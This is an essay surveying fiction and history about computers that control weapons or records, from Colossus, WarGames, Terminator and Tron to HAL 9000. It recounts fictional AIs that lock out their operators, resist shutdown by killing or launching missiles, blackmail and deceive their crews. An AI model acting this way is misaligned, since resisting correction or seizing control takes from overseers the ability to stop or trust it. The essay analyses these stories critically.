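The programmers and the military each have a plan to stop Colossus. Two of the programmers, Johnson and Fisher, try to overload it with data during a routine test, but it notices and has guards shoot them. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024), a scene-by-scene account of the film, adds that Colossus has the bodies left in Forbin's view for 24 hours. The military plans to replace the triggers in the warheads with dummies during maintenance, which should take three years. Then Colossus orders crews to point the missiles at countries outside its control. It can launch missiles but cannot aim them, so technicians have to work on each one, and the conspirators are delighted to have an excuse to finish sooner. Colossus knows about the sabotage but says nothing, and the conspirators assume it hasn't noticed. During a worldwide broadcast in which it calls itself the voice of World Control,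 it detonates two of the warheads in their silos, killing the crews and thousands of others.

People lose control at the handover, when they give Colossus irrevocable control of the weapons and seal it against themselves. The two leaders find this out during the missile exchange, but the exchange does not change their legal or physical power. The link to Guardian makes matters worse by adding the Soviet arsenal, yet refusing it would probably not have saved anyone, since Colossus could have fired a missile in response, just as it did when the link was disconnected. After the handover, humans still maintain and aim the missiles and operate the communications lines, but only as Colossus permits, because it can answer any disobedience with a warhead.

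Once Colossus, the American computer, has a voice, it announces that it and Guardian, the Soviet one, are now one. Published summaries disagree about this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes them as ending the film as a single entity, and Horror Guys says that Colossus "assimilated" its counterpart, which is at least compatible with the announcement. The media scholar Steve Anderson, in an essay on *Colossus*, mistakenly writes that Colossus destroys Guardian. That would have made the film about an American weapon that won the Cold War and then turned on its owners. In the merger, neither country wins, and each government has built half of the system that rules them both.

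Colossus defends its rule by saying that it was asked to prevent war and has done so, that it killed thousands to save millions, and that it will now deal with famine, overpopulation and disease. Susan Calvin made a similar case for Asimov's Machines, which hid their rule rather than broadcasting it as Colossus does. Sci-fi interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* weighs the numbers, putting the deaths from war in human history at between 150 million and one billion. It then gives what seems the best reply, which is that people did back away from nuclear war without a dictator, though only just. The film also gives little reason to trust the machine's judgement on famine or anything else, because viewers hear about its brilliance from Forbin, who has been wrong about it since the first press conference.

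### Is Colossus implausible, and does it spare its makers?

Anderson finds the film's warning "so obvious and implausible at its center as to be disarmingly ineffectual". The audience has to believe that both superpowers would give computers irrevocable control of their missiles, that the President would be complacent about it, and that hardly anyone would voice a doubt. He also complains that the scientists who built Colossus, Forbin above all, escape punishment and blame. He thinks the film treats the disaster as a natural result of the same logic of automation that kept the American war machine running in Vietnam.

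Sci-fi interfaces finds the rest of the plot believable but also asks who could have thought it a good idea to leave out an off switch. In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, the computer scientist David Pynadath (2007) explains the omission by the machine's origins. Colossus came out of a defence programme, and its designers sealed it against human enemies, presumably Soviet ones, whereas HAL 9000 came out of a space programme and can be disconnected by an astronaut. Pynadath is joking when he advises evil computers to seek funding from agencies "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself", but the reasoning is sound. A general in 1970 would have seen any switch that could disable the American deterrent as a target for Soviet agents. That fear is justified in Jones's novel, where Fisher, one of Forbin's senior mathematicians, turns out to be a Soviet spy.

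That explains the radiation barrier, but not why nobody runs Colossus for a year with its missiles disconnected, or why the President hands over every weapon on the first night. Anderson is right about this, and the real systems support him. SAGE left the shooting to pilots, and NORAD's officers judged every warning themselves. The novel handles this better than the film, since Forbin has misgivings about giving a machine absolute military power and the President brushes them aside. In the film, about the nearest thing to an objection is the Secretary of Defense's half-serious remark that he may be out of a job.

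Anderson's charge that the makers go unpunished is harder to reconcile with the film. Kuprin, Johnson and Fisher all die on the machine's orders. Forbin becomes a prisoner who has to undress for a camera, and his remark that *Frankenstein* ought to be required reading for all scientists suggests that he blames himself. The makers are therefore not "immune from punishment", but Anderson has noticed something real, because no human institution holds them to account. Both governments lie about the destroyed town and then lose the power to hold an inquiry, so no court or newspaper asks who approved the design. Colossus punishes people for being disobedient or unnecessary, regardless of whether they were responsible, and it spares Forbin, the man most at fault, because he is useful.

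(Anderson also presumes that Jones named his machine after the Colossus that British codebreakers used in the Second World War. Britain kept that computer secret until the 1970s, so Jones would have needed inside knowledge, and the word is an obvious name for something enormous.)

### Sabotage, procedure and secrecy

Colossus acts on its own judgement, but in several stories from the same period the computer has none, or people lose control before it can use any.

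In the film *Gog* (1954), a computer called NOVAC runs the equipment at a secret underground laboratory in the American desert, where scientists are planning a space station. The equipment starts killing the scientists, one of whom freezes to death in his own test chamber. An investigator from Washington learns that foreign agents hid a radio receiver in NOVAC while it was being built in Switzerland, and that an enemy aircraft, which radar cannot detect, has been sending the computer orders. One of NOVAC's two robots tries to set off the laboratory's reactor, and the danger ends only when American jets destroy the aircraft.

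In *Gog*, NOVAC obeys whoever holds the transmitter and never rebels, but its operators cannot tell the enemy's commands from a malfunction. The remedy is simply to remove the enemy, after which the computer can be trusted again. *Colossus* inverts this comforting idea, because Forbin is locked out of the computer by the same measures that would have stopped the saboteurs in *Gog*.

In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, an equipment fault rather than a computer with its own aims sends an attack order to a group of American bombers. Soviet jamming prevents the crews from checking the order by radio. They fly past the point after which their instructions tell them to ignore any spoken recall, because an enemy could imitate the voice. When the jamming stops, the President orders the lead pilot to turn back and the pilot's wife pleads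 with him, but he has been trained to expect such a trick and flies on.

In *Fail-Safe*, the bomber pilot is a human in the loop, but he has orders to ignore spoken commands to turn back. The rule is a sensible precaution against deception, and he follows it even when the commands are real. His bomber gets through and destroys Moscow. To persuade the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident and prevent a general war, the President has an American aircraft drop nuclear bombs on New York.

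The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show why it matters whether a procedure requires evidence to continue an attack or to stop one. At Strategic Air Command, an officer who received a warning had to alert the bombers, but further steps required more people to agree, and if the sensors detected nothing, that counted against going on. In *Fail-Safe*, the bombers need fresh evidence to stop, and the procedure rejects the only evidence anybody can offer. In October 1960, before Burdick and Wheeler published the novel, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon that briefly looked like a missile attack.

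In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general who has lost his mind uses an emergency plan to send his bombers against the Soviet Union, and only he knows the code that would allow a recall message to reach them. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has secretly built a doomsday machine that can kill all life on the surface of the earth. Computers will set it off automatically if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the machine.

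Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, approves of the principle. A deterrent works by frightening the enemy, and one that no human can call off is more frightening than one that depends on a leader's nerve. He objects that the Soviets have told nobody about the machine. They were going to announce it the following Monday, because their premier likes surprises. Irrevocable control has a strategic purpose in the film, but withholding information about the machine defeats it. Kubrick plays this as farce, but the argument is sound, because the machine would have deterred any sane commander who knew about it.

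In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which could launch a retaliatory strike if, for instance, nuclear bombs were going off and nobody could contact the leadership. The National Security Archive compares it to the doomsday machine in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* but calls it semi-automatic, since a few officers in a deep bunker would have had to launch the rockets that transmitted the order. Even so, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy about so much automation under so few people. As far as outsiders can tell, Perimeter shared the film's reasoning but, unlike the film's machine, needed officers to carry out the launch.

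"The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode of March 1968, is as much about machines replacing workers as about war. Starfleet installs the M-5 computer on the *Enterprise* to see whether it can run the ship with a crew of twenty. M-5 at first outperforms Captain Kirk, but then it destroys an unmanned freighter. When Kirk orders the crew to disconnect it, it surrounds itself with a force field and kills a crewman while drawing power from the engines. The crew find a circuit they can cut, but then learn that M-5 has rerouted its controls and left that circuit active as a decoy. During a war game, M-5 attacks friendly ships with full-strength weapons and kills everyone aboard one of them.

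M-5's inventor, Richard Daystrom, modelled the computer's mind on his own, and it has acquired his desperation to succeed along with his morals. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek observes that Daystrom tries to protect his creation after it goes wrong, whereas Forbin turns against his. Kirk regains the ship by arguing that M-5, whose purpose is to save lives, has committed murder. M-5 believes that murderers deserve death, so it shuts itself down and leaves the ship undefended. The argument works only because M-5 has a conscience, which Daystrom gave it more or less by accident. It would never work on Colossus, which has already counted its victims and considers their deaths worthwhile.

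Osamu Tezuka's manga *Phoenix: Future*, which began serialisation in 1967, is set in the year 3404, when the remaining humans live in five underground cities run by computers. The computers in charge of two of the cities disagree over a fugitive. Each assumes it is infallible, so neither has any reason to compromise, and they go to war. Nuclear explosions destroy all five cities, including the three that had no part in the dispute.

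Tezuka's people could presumably have refused to fight, but they have lost the habit of refusing because they let the computers settle everything. Since they believe their computer cannot be wrong, they have no grounds for asking it to reconsider. Tezuka goes further than Asimov by having two supposedly infallible computers contradict each other, which means at least one must be wrong. The people discover this too late to help them. Jones's story begins similarly, but its two computers, Colossus and Guardian, agree with each other and dictate to everyone else.

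### WarGames: taking the officers out

*WarGames* (1983), the film that prompted President Reagan to ask his generals about computer security, opens in a missile silo. Two officers receive an order to launch and unlock their keys. The senior officer wants to speak to someone before he kills twenty million people, and he refuses to turn his key when he can't get through. His colleague draws a gun on him. The order is a test, and 22 per cent of the officers who took it failed to launch.

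At NORAD, an official named McKittrick uses this figure to argue for replacing the officers with computer-controlled equipment. He says the president would still decide whether to go to war, and the machines would only make sure that his order took effect. General Beringer, who commands NORAD, dislikes the idea, but McKittrick gets his way. WOPR, a computer that has spent years playing simulated wars to find the best strategy, is now connected to the missiles.

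McKittrick's case is stronger than it first appears, because an enemy who knew that a fifth of the missiles would stay in the ground might risk an attack. But he counts every refusal as a fault. The man in the silo wanted confirmation from a second source before doing something irreversible, and NORAD staff ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by seeking the same kind of confirmation. The test could not distinguish officers who would never launch from officers who would launch once they were sure.

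A teenager, David Lightman, reaches WOPR by telephone while looking for unreleased computer games. He gets in with a password left by its designer, Stephen Falken, who used the name of his dead son, Joshua. David chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War, takes the Soviet side and picks his targets. NORAD's screens show the attack as if it were real. Something similar had happened in November 1979, when a simulation reached the live display, but WOPR keeps playing to win after David hangs up. It does not distinguish the real American missiles from the simulated Soviet ones.

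David tracks down Falken, and they reach NORAD as the screens show an all-out Soviet attack. Falken urges General Beringer not to retaliate. Beringer has staff telephone bases that, according to the screens, have just been destroyed. The people there answer, so a second source of information has again shown that the computer's is false.

The real alarms would have ended there, but WOPR is still playing to win and tries to fire the American missiles itself. It needs a launch code, which it begins working out character by character. It rejects every password the technicians enter, including Joshua. When Beringer suggests unplugging it, McKittrick explains that the computers in the silos would treat its silence as a sign that NORAD had been destroyed and carry out their last instructions. His own modernisation has allowed the machine to lock out its operators and made the missiles so dependent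 on it that switching it off would launch them. It has also removed the officers with keys who might have refused to launch.

In *WarGames* (1983), David gets the military computer WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself. It draws every game and learns that it always will. It then runs through every strategy for nuclear war and finds no winner in any of them. WOPR concludes that "the only winning move is not to play" and offers a game of chess. It has already found the launch code but doesn't use it.

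At the end of *WarGames*, WOPR stops without anyone overriding it, because Falken built it to learn from games and it happened to be playing one that nobody can win. If one of its simulations had shown a clear American victory, the same reasoning would have led it to launch. As in "The Ultimate Computer", the computer stops itself after a human finds the right thing to say.

### Skynet: the off switch as the trigger

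James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is mostly about a robot assassin, and Skynet, the computer behind it, never appears. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes Skynet in a few sentences. It was a defence network that people connected to everything and trusted to run everything. It decided that all humans were a threat, whichever side they were on, and started a nuclear war. Reese was born after the war and can only repeat what survivors told him, so he does not explain how Skynet made the decision or whether anyone tried to prevent it.

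*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how Skynet gains control of the weapons, in steps that resemble those in *Colossus* and *WarGames*. A company called Cyberdyne develops a new kind of processor. The military fits it to stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and have a perfect record. Because of that record, Congress funds Skynet, and the government removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

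The most believable part of Skynet's story in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) is its good record. Nobody in the film hands everything over on the first night, as the President does in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). There is evidence behind each step, but it comes from flying bombers and is little help in predicting how Skynet will behave when somebody tries to switch it off, which can be tested only once.

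Colossus needs people to aim its missiles and build its extensions, so it threatens them, and anyone who obeys has a fair chance of living. Skynet makes no demands, and obedience would save nobody, so the heroes have to act before it exists. In all three stories, an attempt to disconnect a computer causes or threatens to cause a missile launch. A prudent operator who had seen these films might well hesitate to disconnect a computer, and that hesitation would itself be a loss of control, even if the machine were harmless.

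The second film also shows an engineer accounting for his work, which Anderson found missing from *Colossus*. Miles Dyson, who is designing the processor at Cyberdyne, has been working from a broken chip and a metal arm, the remains of the first film's robot, which his employers keep in a vault. He once asked where they came from, and his superiors told him not to ask. When he learns what his work will cause, he helps to destroy it and dies in the laboratory. Here only people withhold information, years before Skynet exists.

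*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* opened in July 1991, less than six months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. When the boy John Connor hears that Skynet will attack Russia, he asks why, since the Russians are now America's friends. The Terminator answers that Russia would still fire its missiles in return, which is all Skynet needs from it.

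## 1965 to 1985: computers that keep the records

Few people in the 1960s came near the computers that tracked bombers, but many received bills produced by a computer. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, puts the number of computers in the United States at about 5,400 at the start of the decade and more than 74,000 by 1970. Companies used them most successfully for clerical work. In fiction about these clerical computers, a wrong entry in a file can ruin someone's life.

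### The National Data Center

In April 1965 a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles asked the American government to set up a national data center. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history of the proposal, reports that the committee had found more than 600 major sets of data at 20 agencies, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often couldn't find out what data existed, although the public had paid for it. The center would collect the tapes and give scholars totals and other results without revealing anyone's individual answers.

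Useful statistics often require linked records. To find out whether job training raises incomes, for example, a researcher has to match each trainee's training and earnings records. A computer that can link records for a million people can also print everything it holds on any one of them. At congressional hearings in the summer of 1966, Ruggles and other supporters could not explain how their center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers.

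Cornelius Gallagher, the congressman who led the opposition to the proposed statistical center, feared that it would end up holding tax, census, credit, health, school and even police records. He accepted that nobody in the government intended this, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" under years of pressure to add more. He listed five dangers: errors in the data, distortions from faulty equipment, misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality. A Senate survey then found that federal agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals, many of them irrelevant to the agencies' work.

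The newspapers mostly wrote about tyranny. One headline called the center "A Giant Peeping Tom", and the *New York Times* predicted an Orwellian nightmare. *Time* reported that Gallagher and others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire". The writer Vance Packard told Gallagher's subcommittee that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". Arthur Miller, who wrote *The Atlantic*'s November 1967 cover story on the subject, worried more about mistakes than about abuse, according to Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014).

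By 1968 the plan had the support of five government reports but had met what the newspaper article *Americans on File* called "a wall of hostility". That August, Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until someone had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it. Bassney and Clemens (2023) argue in *When the State Chooses Not to See* that its absence left a vacuum that was later filled. Kraus traces the Privacy Act of 1974 back to the dispute. The act lets Americans see many of the federal records about themselves and ask for corrections.

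### From a book bill to a death sentence

Dickson's *Computers Don't Argue* (1965) tells a story about mistakes entirely through letters, memos and punch cards. It appeared the year before the hearings, so Dickson can't have been responding to them. Anderson notes in *Punch Card Chaos* that screen comedies of the period show a computer failing by having it spew cards all over the room, whereas Dickson's cards arrive in good order and look official.

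Walter Child, of Panduk, Michigan, pays his book club for Kipling's *Kim* and finds that half the pages are missing. He returns it and asks for another copy or his money back. The club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped* instead, with a bill for $4.98. He sends that book back too, with an explanation. Anyone at the club who read his letter could cancel the bill, but apparently nobody reads it, and he gets only more punch cards and a form letter from the collection manager, Samuel Grimes.

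The club passes the debt to a collection agency, which adds interest and hires a lawyer. Child is delighted to be writing to a human being at last. The lawyer answers that he has no information about any returned book, and that the club would hardly have retained him if Child's account were true. He could settle the question by telephoning the club, but he takes the existence of the bill as proof that the bill is right. (The welfare debts in *The Chancellor Trap* rested on much the same presumption.)

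A small-claims court in Chicago enters a judgment for $15.66 and sends a card to Panduk so that a court there can collect the money. On the card, the amount appears where the statute number should be. The Panduk clerk sees a number in the 1500s, recognizes it as a criminal statute, and sends the card to a colleague on the criminal side. He comes closest of anyone in the story to catching the mistake, because he notices that something doesn't fit. But he only asks whose computer should have the card, and doesn't ask why a small-claims court is reporting a crime.

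The criminal records office changes statute 1566 to 1567, which is kidnapping, and marks the change as a correction. The records now also list Walter A. Child as "A. Walter", so the word "child" can be read as describing the victim. *Computer makes mistake over a late library book* (2018) quotes a message in which the Panduk police ask their colleagues in Chicago to find a man wanted for the "kidnap of child named Robert Louis Stevenson". Officers arrest Child at the book club, where he has gone to confront Grimes. They could check his papers against the warrant, but they record his real name as an alias.

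The judge who has to sentence him can't find a transcript of the trial, because there was no trial. He asks the records division whether the victim, Stevenson, was harmed, and a clerk submits the name to the United States Statistics Office. The office replies, correctly, that Stevenson is dead and that he died at 44. It offers further information, such as the date of his death, which would have ended the case, but the clerk declines. The head of records finds the name faintly familiar, remembers something about pirates and buried loot, and suggests a gangland killing.

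Child's court-appointed lawyer, Reynolds, then convinces the judge in less than three minutes that his client is innocent. But the judge has to go by the existing computerised records, which show a conviction, and the victim's death makes execution compulsory. Both men appeal to the governor, who is away in Berlin and then Washington. The prison warden offers to help Child escape, but Child hears that the governor is back and decides to wait for the pardon. The governor signs it the day before the execution. The state's routing service sends it back because he left off his routing number, and tells him to resubmit it the following Tuesday with a form signed by his superior.

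Until the sentencing in Dickson's story, the people who handle the case have the power to stop it but don't find out what is wrong. After that, everyone who matters knows but can't act in time. No character has both the authority and the knowledge, unlike the hospital nurse in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, who had both.

The computers in the story have no goals of their own and do roughly what people have set them up to do. Errors in the data came first on Gallagher's list, but his remedy would not have saved Child, whose troubles begin and grow without any central data bank. Each office sends the next one a conclusion without the evidence for it. A merged file might have helped by putting the book bill next to the kidnapping conviction, though it could equally have spread the error faster. A right to ask for corrections wouldn't have been enough either, since Child spends months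 asking for them and needed somebody with a duty to answer him.

The contrived plot depends on an unlikely series of incurious officials and on several laws Dickson made up, including one that shortens the time for appeals because computers have made record-keeping so efficient. The story is a poor forecast, but each separate failure in it is ordinary enough. *Computer makes mistake over a late library book* was prompted by a question from a reader who remembered the story as being about a man who forgot to return a library book. That version makes the victim slightly to blame, but in Dickson's story he is never at fault.

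### Words and clearances

Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* came out in the same year. A secret agent, Lemmy Caution, drives into the city posing as a journalist, with orders to deal with its leading scientist, Professor von Braun, and destroy Alpha 60, the computer that runs it (BFI's *Jean-Luc Godard’s dystopian sci-fi classic Alphaville turns 50* outlines the plot). The Bible in his hotel room is a dictionary. The professor's daughter, Natacha, says words disappear from it almost every day. When she looks up "conscience", the word has gone, and the hotel brings a new edition.

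The censor circuits in Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" refuse to answer certain questions, so people know that information is being withheld. When a word disappears from Alphaville's dictionary, no refusal alerts citizens to the loss. Sketches of Time's *Swimmers About to Dive* points out that citizens must also say "because" and never "why". The ban on "why" may be the more practical measure. A city can probably function without the word "tenderness", but people who may not ask for reasons can't question any decision Alpha 60 makes, so the computer stays opaque without having to hide any files.

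Removing words from the dictionary probably does not control thought, even within Godard's film *Alphaville*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts semantic theory among Godard's sources, but few linguists defend the strong form of the idea, that people cannot think what they have no word for. In the film, Natacha remembers some of the lost words and misses them, and "love" comes back to her fairly quickly after Caution gives her a book of Paul Éluard's poems. The state also shoots people at a public swimming pool for weeping, which suggests that removing words has not been enough to suppress emotion.

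The critic Richard Brody, in Sabzian's *Alphaville, une étrange aventure de Lemmy Caution*, describes the city's rulers as technocrats in thrall to their machines, so the rulers share the blame. Caution shoots the professor and sets Alpha 60 a riddle that wrecks it. As it fails, the citizens stagger along the corridors. Natacha escapes and manages to say "I love you". Anderson, in *Humanist Critique*, complains that films of this period too often answer the computer by saying that humans at least have feelings. *Alphaville* is open to the charge, since it focuses much more on feelings than on who will run the city afterwards.

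*Paranoia* (1984), a tabletop role-playing game by Greg Costikyan, Dan Gelber and Eric Goldberg, has rules that restrict what characters are allowed to know. One player, the gamemaster, describes the world and speaks for the Computer, which governs an underground city called Alpha Complex. The others play its agents. Everyone has a security clearance named after a colour, from infrared at the bottom to ultraviolet at the top, and corridors, equipment and information are classified the same way. A red-clearance citizen commits treason by walking down a yellow corridor or by knowing something reserved for yellow, even if it is harmless. An agent may be ordered to repair a machine without being allowed to read its manual.

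The agents in *Paranoia* must find traitors, meaning mutants and members of secret societies, but each agent is secretly both. The rules of the game are also classified. If a player shows too much knowledge of them, the gamemaster can execute the player's character, and a clone takes the character's place. Players therefore have to decide whether it is safe to ask a question, while readers of Walter Child's story only watch him fail to get an answer.

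The Computer in the role-playing game *Paranoia* wants to protect its citizens and is terrified of Communists. But it executes people for what they know, so they hide the truth from it, and it may be the worst-informed party in Alpha Complex. Godard's *Alphaville* doesn't show this problem, though Alpha 60 also questions people, and a city that has abolished "why" must also be bad at reporting its own faults.

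### Opening the files

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) takes place in a twenty-first-century America where a single data net holds everybody's records. Officials and companies can look up ordinary people, but not the other way round. Nick Haflinger, who has run away from a government school for gifted children, lives under a series of false identities, entering each into the net by telephone with a stolen code. At the end he releases a "worm", a program that copies itself through the net and makes the net's secret contents, including evidence of official corruption, available to anyone who asks.

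The government can't remove the worm without dismantling the net, which the country can't do without, so Haflinger has in effect imposed irrevocable control. Brunner clearly approves, and the reader probably should too, given who held the secrets before. But nobody voted for it, and the files are already open by the time the novel ends with a ballot on how the country should be run. Haflinger's announcement that there are "no more secrets" also seems at odds with Hearing Aid, a telephone service in the same novel that people love because it lets them talk to someone in complete confidence. An open net helps citizens whom officials have cheated, but it can also expose private information such as an embarrassing medical history.

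In the Disney film *Tron* (1982), Dillinger has risen to run the company ENCOM after stealing several successful video games from his colleague Kevin Flynn, a programmer. The proof is a file somewhere in the company's computer. When Flynn tries to reach it from outside, Dillinger suspends access for a group of employees, including Alan Bradley, who is writing a security program called Tron to monitor the Master Control Program, which runs the system. The suspension therefore also happens to stop the only check on the Master Control Program.

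The lockout is treated as office routine. Dillinger gives a plausible security reason, and Bradley grumbles and goes back to his desk. An older colleague protests that computers exist to serve their users' requests, and Dillinger replies that they exist to do the company's business. Dillinger soon finds that the system can overrule him too. The Master Control Program has been absorbing other companies' programs and wants to move on to the Pentagon. When he objects, it overrides him by threatening to give the press the evidence of his theft, which it holds in its records.

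In *Tron*, programs look like people inside the machine, and the Master Control Program forces those who still believe in users to fight to the death in games. It uses a laser to bring Flynn into the machine, where he helps the program Tron destroy it. Employees then regain access, a printer produces proof that Flynn's work was stolen, and Flynn takes charge of ENCOM. He is a nicer boss, but nothing in the film would stop him from suspending employees' access.

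### The computer priesthood

In *Computer Lib*, Ted Nelson (1974), a writer trained in sociology who called himself a computer fan, argued that everybody should understand computers. He complained that a "priesthood" of experts controlled the machines and gave outsiders unintelligible answers, and so had a stranglehold on every large organisation. He did not think these experts were unusually wicked, since doctors and lawyers also hoard knowledge, but people could not avoid computers. He wrote that even members of Congress were failing to get information stored in a computer.

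Nelson told the public to stop being angry with "the computer" and start being angry with the people who used it as an excuse. Almost everyone in "Computers Don't Argue", which appeared nine years earlier, uses the computer this way. The description fits *Tron* only in part, because Dillinger hides behind a computer that has plans of its own. Neither *Tron* nor *The Shockwave Rider* offers Nelson's remedy. In both, the public waits for renegade experts, Flynn and Haflinger respectively, to give it access.

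Steve Anderson, who criticised *Colossus* for sparing its makers, finds the same priesthood in American film and television from 1950 to 1980. His *Three Modes of Critique* describes stories that set a rugged individual with no technology against an institution with a great deal of it. He thinks these stories discourage ordinary people from seeking a middle ground and leave technical skill to the experts. Lemmy Caution, with his pistol and his poems, is a good French example of such a hero. Haflinger and Flynn don't fit the pattern, because they beat the institution through superior computer skills.

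In *Socially Normative Critique*, Anderson also concludes that Hollywood continued to portray the priests as a "white, privileged male elite", with members of minorities occasionally appearing as hapless operators of a computer about to go wrong. In the real industry, however, IBM recruited women as programmers with a 1957 brochure called "My Fair Ladies", and women did high-level programming for SAGE.

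None of this section's five works appears in the sample of titles in his *Media Chronology*, so they provide a small independent test of his account, which mostly holds. Natacha works as a programmer for Alpha 60, but the film treats her as someone for Caution to rescue. In *Tron*, a woman scientist helps develop the laser, but white men fight over who controls the system. In Dickson's story, the officials who decide Child's fate are men, and the governor's secretary is a woman. *Paranoia* fits least well because the players invent the characters and the game ranks them by colour code.

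### Did the studios want computers to look bad?

Anderson also offers a commercial explanation. He argues that early films attacking television reflected the studios' fear of a competitor, and that 1990s films about virtual reality raised hopes the real equipment was bound to disappoint, which sent audiences back to their usual screens. He extends the argument to mainframe computers in a single sentence.

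The extension to computers is weak because computers, unlike television, did not compete with cinema for evening audiences. IBM partly sponsored the romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957), in which a computer arrives in a reference library, and lent the equipment and people to run it. Ensmenger calls the film unambiguously positive about computers, although the psychologist Terry Landau lists its computer as the first popular computer villain. Anderson's *Introduction* also promises to take the films' criticisms seriously without reducing them to reflections of economic developments, and explaining them by a commercial motive comes close to that reduction.

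It explains even less about the five works here, three of which are neither film nor television. Dickson sold his story to *Analog*, a magazine for people who liked technology. *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer hobbyists, reprinted it in a 1977 anthology, presumably because its readers found the story funny. Disney had good reason to make computers attractive when it released *Tron*, which contained at least fifteen minutes of computer-generated imagery and had an accompanying arcade game. The film accordingly presents video games favorably and criticizes only the company mainframe. Godard was attacking technocracy, in a film he shot on a small budget in the streets of Paris.

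*Paranoia*, a tabletop game about a deranged computer, fits Anderson's theory best, because by 1984 home computers were competing with tabletop games for the same customers. But there is no sign that its designers were defending their trade, and one of them, Costikyan, later made computer games. Landau's simpler explanation, that villains are more fascinating than heroes, resembles Bostrom's good-story bias. It accounts for *Tron* and *Paranoia* without any theory of the market, but not for Dickson's story, which has no villain.

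## 1968 to 1984: computers that keep secrets from the crew

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 is under orders to keep a secret from two of the five people aboard his spaceship, and he kills four of the five. The American Film Institute ranks him thirteenth among film villains, though later versions of the story put most of the blame on his orders. In Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979), the ship's computer also hides an order from its crew, but this computer works exactly as its owner intends.

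### What HAL does

The *Discovery* is flying to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three scientists in hibernation. HAL runs the whole ship, including life support. Modemac's *Part 4*, a commentary on this stretch of the film, describes the two men as little more than HAL's caretakers. HAL tells a television interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or "distorted information". But he withholds the real purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, on the orders of the officials who planned the flight.

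HAL then raises the subject himself by asking Bowman whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. He mentions rumours of something dug up on the moon, the tight security, and the three men who trained separately and came aboard already asleep. The audience knows the rumours are true. Earlier in the film, as University of Manchester's *2001* recounts, officials hide the discovery behind a story about an epidemic at the moon base. Bowman asks whether HAL is working on his psychology report about the crew. HAL says of course he is, and apologises for being "a bit silly". Then he says "just a moment" twice and reports that the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna that links the ship to Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

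Idyllopus Press' *2001*, a shot-by-shot analysis of the film, suggests that HAL is testing Bowman, who reveals nothing. HAL may also be hoping that Bowman will guess what HAL is hiding, which would end the secrecy without HAL having to disobey. Or HAL may really be writing a psychology report.

Bowman brings in the AE-35 unit, and tests find nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL replies that the discrepancy "can only be attributable to human error", a line that Shmoop's *2001* quotes. Viewers never learn whether he is lying or mistaken. Either way, his fault report gives the crew wrong information, so it doesn't count as withholding, lockout or override.

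Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, a small craft for work outside the ship, and tell HAL to rotate it. He doesn't respond, so they assume he can't hear them. They agree to disconnect his higher functions if the unit turns out not to be faulty, but HAL reads their lips through the window. From then on he hides that he knows their plan, though nobody ordered him to.

When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL overrides his control of the pod and drives it at him. Bowman hurries out in another pod to recover the body and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping scientists. They have given no orders for HAL to override, and they die without knowing that anything is wrong.

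Bowman returns and tells HAL to open the pod bay doors. In the most famous lockout in fiction, HAL refuses, leaving the ship's commander physically locked outside in a vacuum. According to a transcript in a University of Illinois course file, HAL says that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", and admits to the lip-reading only when Bowman asks where HAL got the idea that the astronauts meant to disconnect him.

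HAL has no control over the manual emergency airlock, and Bowman gets in by blowing the door off his pod and jumping across without a helmet. He goes to the room that holds HAL's memory and removes the modules one at a time. HAL can only plead with him, and Shmoop also quotes the plea, in which HAL admits to "some very poor decisions recently" and says that he is afraid. This human override works because HAL's designers, unlike those of Colossus, left people physical access to the computer.

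As HAL stops, a recording plays. Heywood Floyd, the official who visited the moon base, explains that scientists found the first evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth buried on the moon, and that it sent a powerful radio signal towards Jupiter. He says that, for security reasons, nobody on board except HAL has known this. Floyd made the recording for the whole crew to watch on arrival, but only one of them is still alive.

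### Kubrick's explanations, used and unused

Bowman learns from Floyd's recording what HAL was hiding, but not why HAL killed anyone. Kubrick could have supplied a reason, because he and his co-writer, the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, had already written one. The Script Savant's *2001* reproduces a draft screenplay with pages dated as late as December 1965. In this version, Poole has heard that the sleeping men know something about the mission that he and Bowman don't. They decide to ask HAL, reasoning that nobody would keep anything from him. Poole puts a series of statements to HAL, ending with the claim that the mission's only purpose is to continue the space programme and learn more about the planets, and HAL answers, "That's true."

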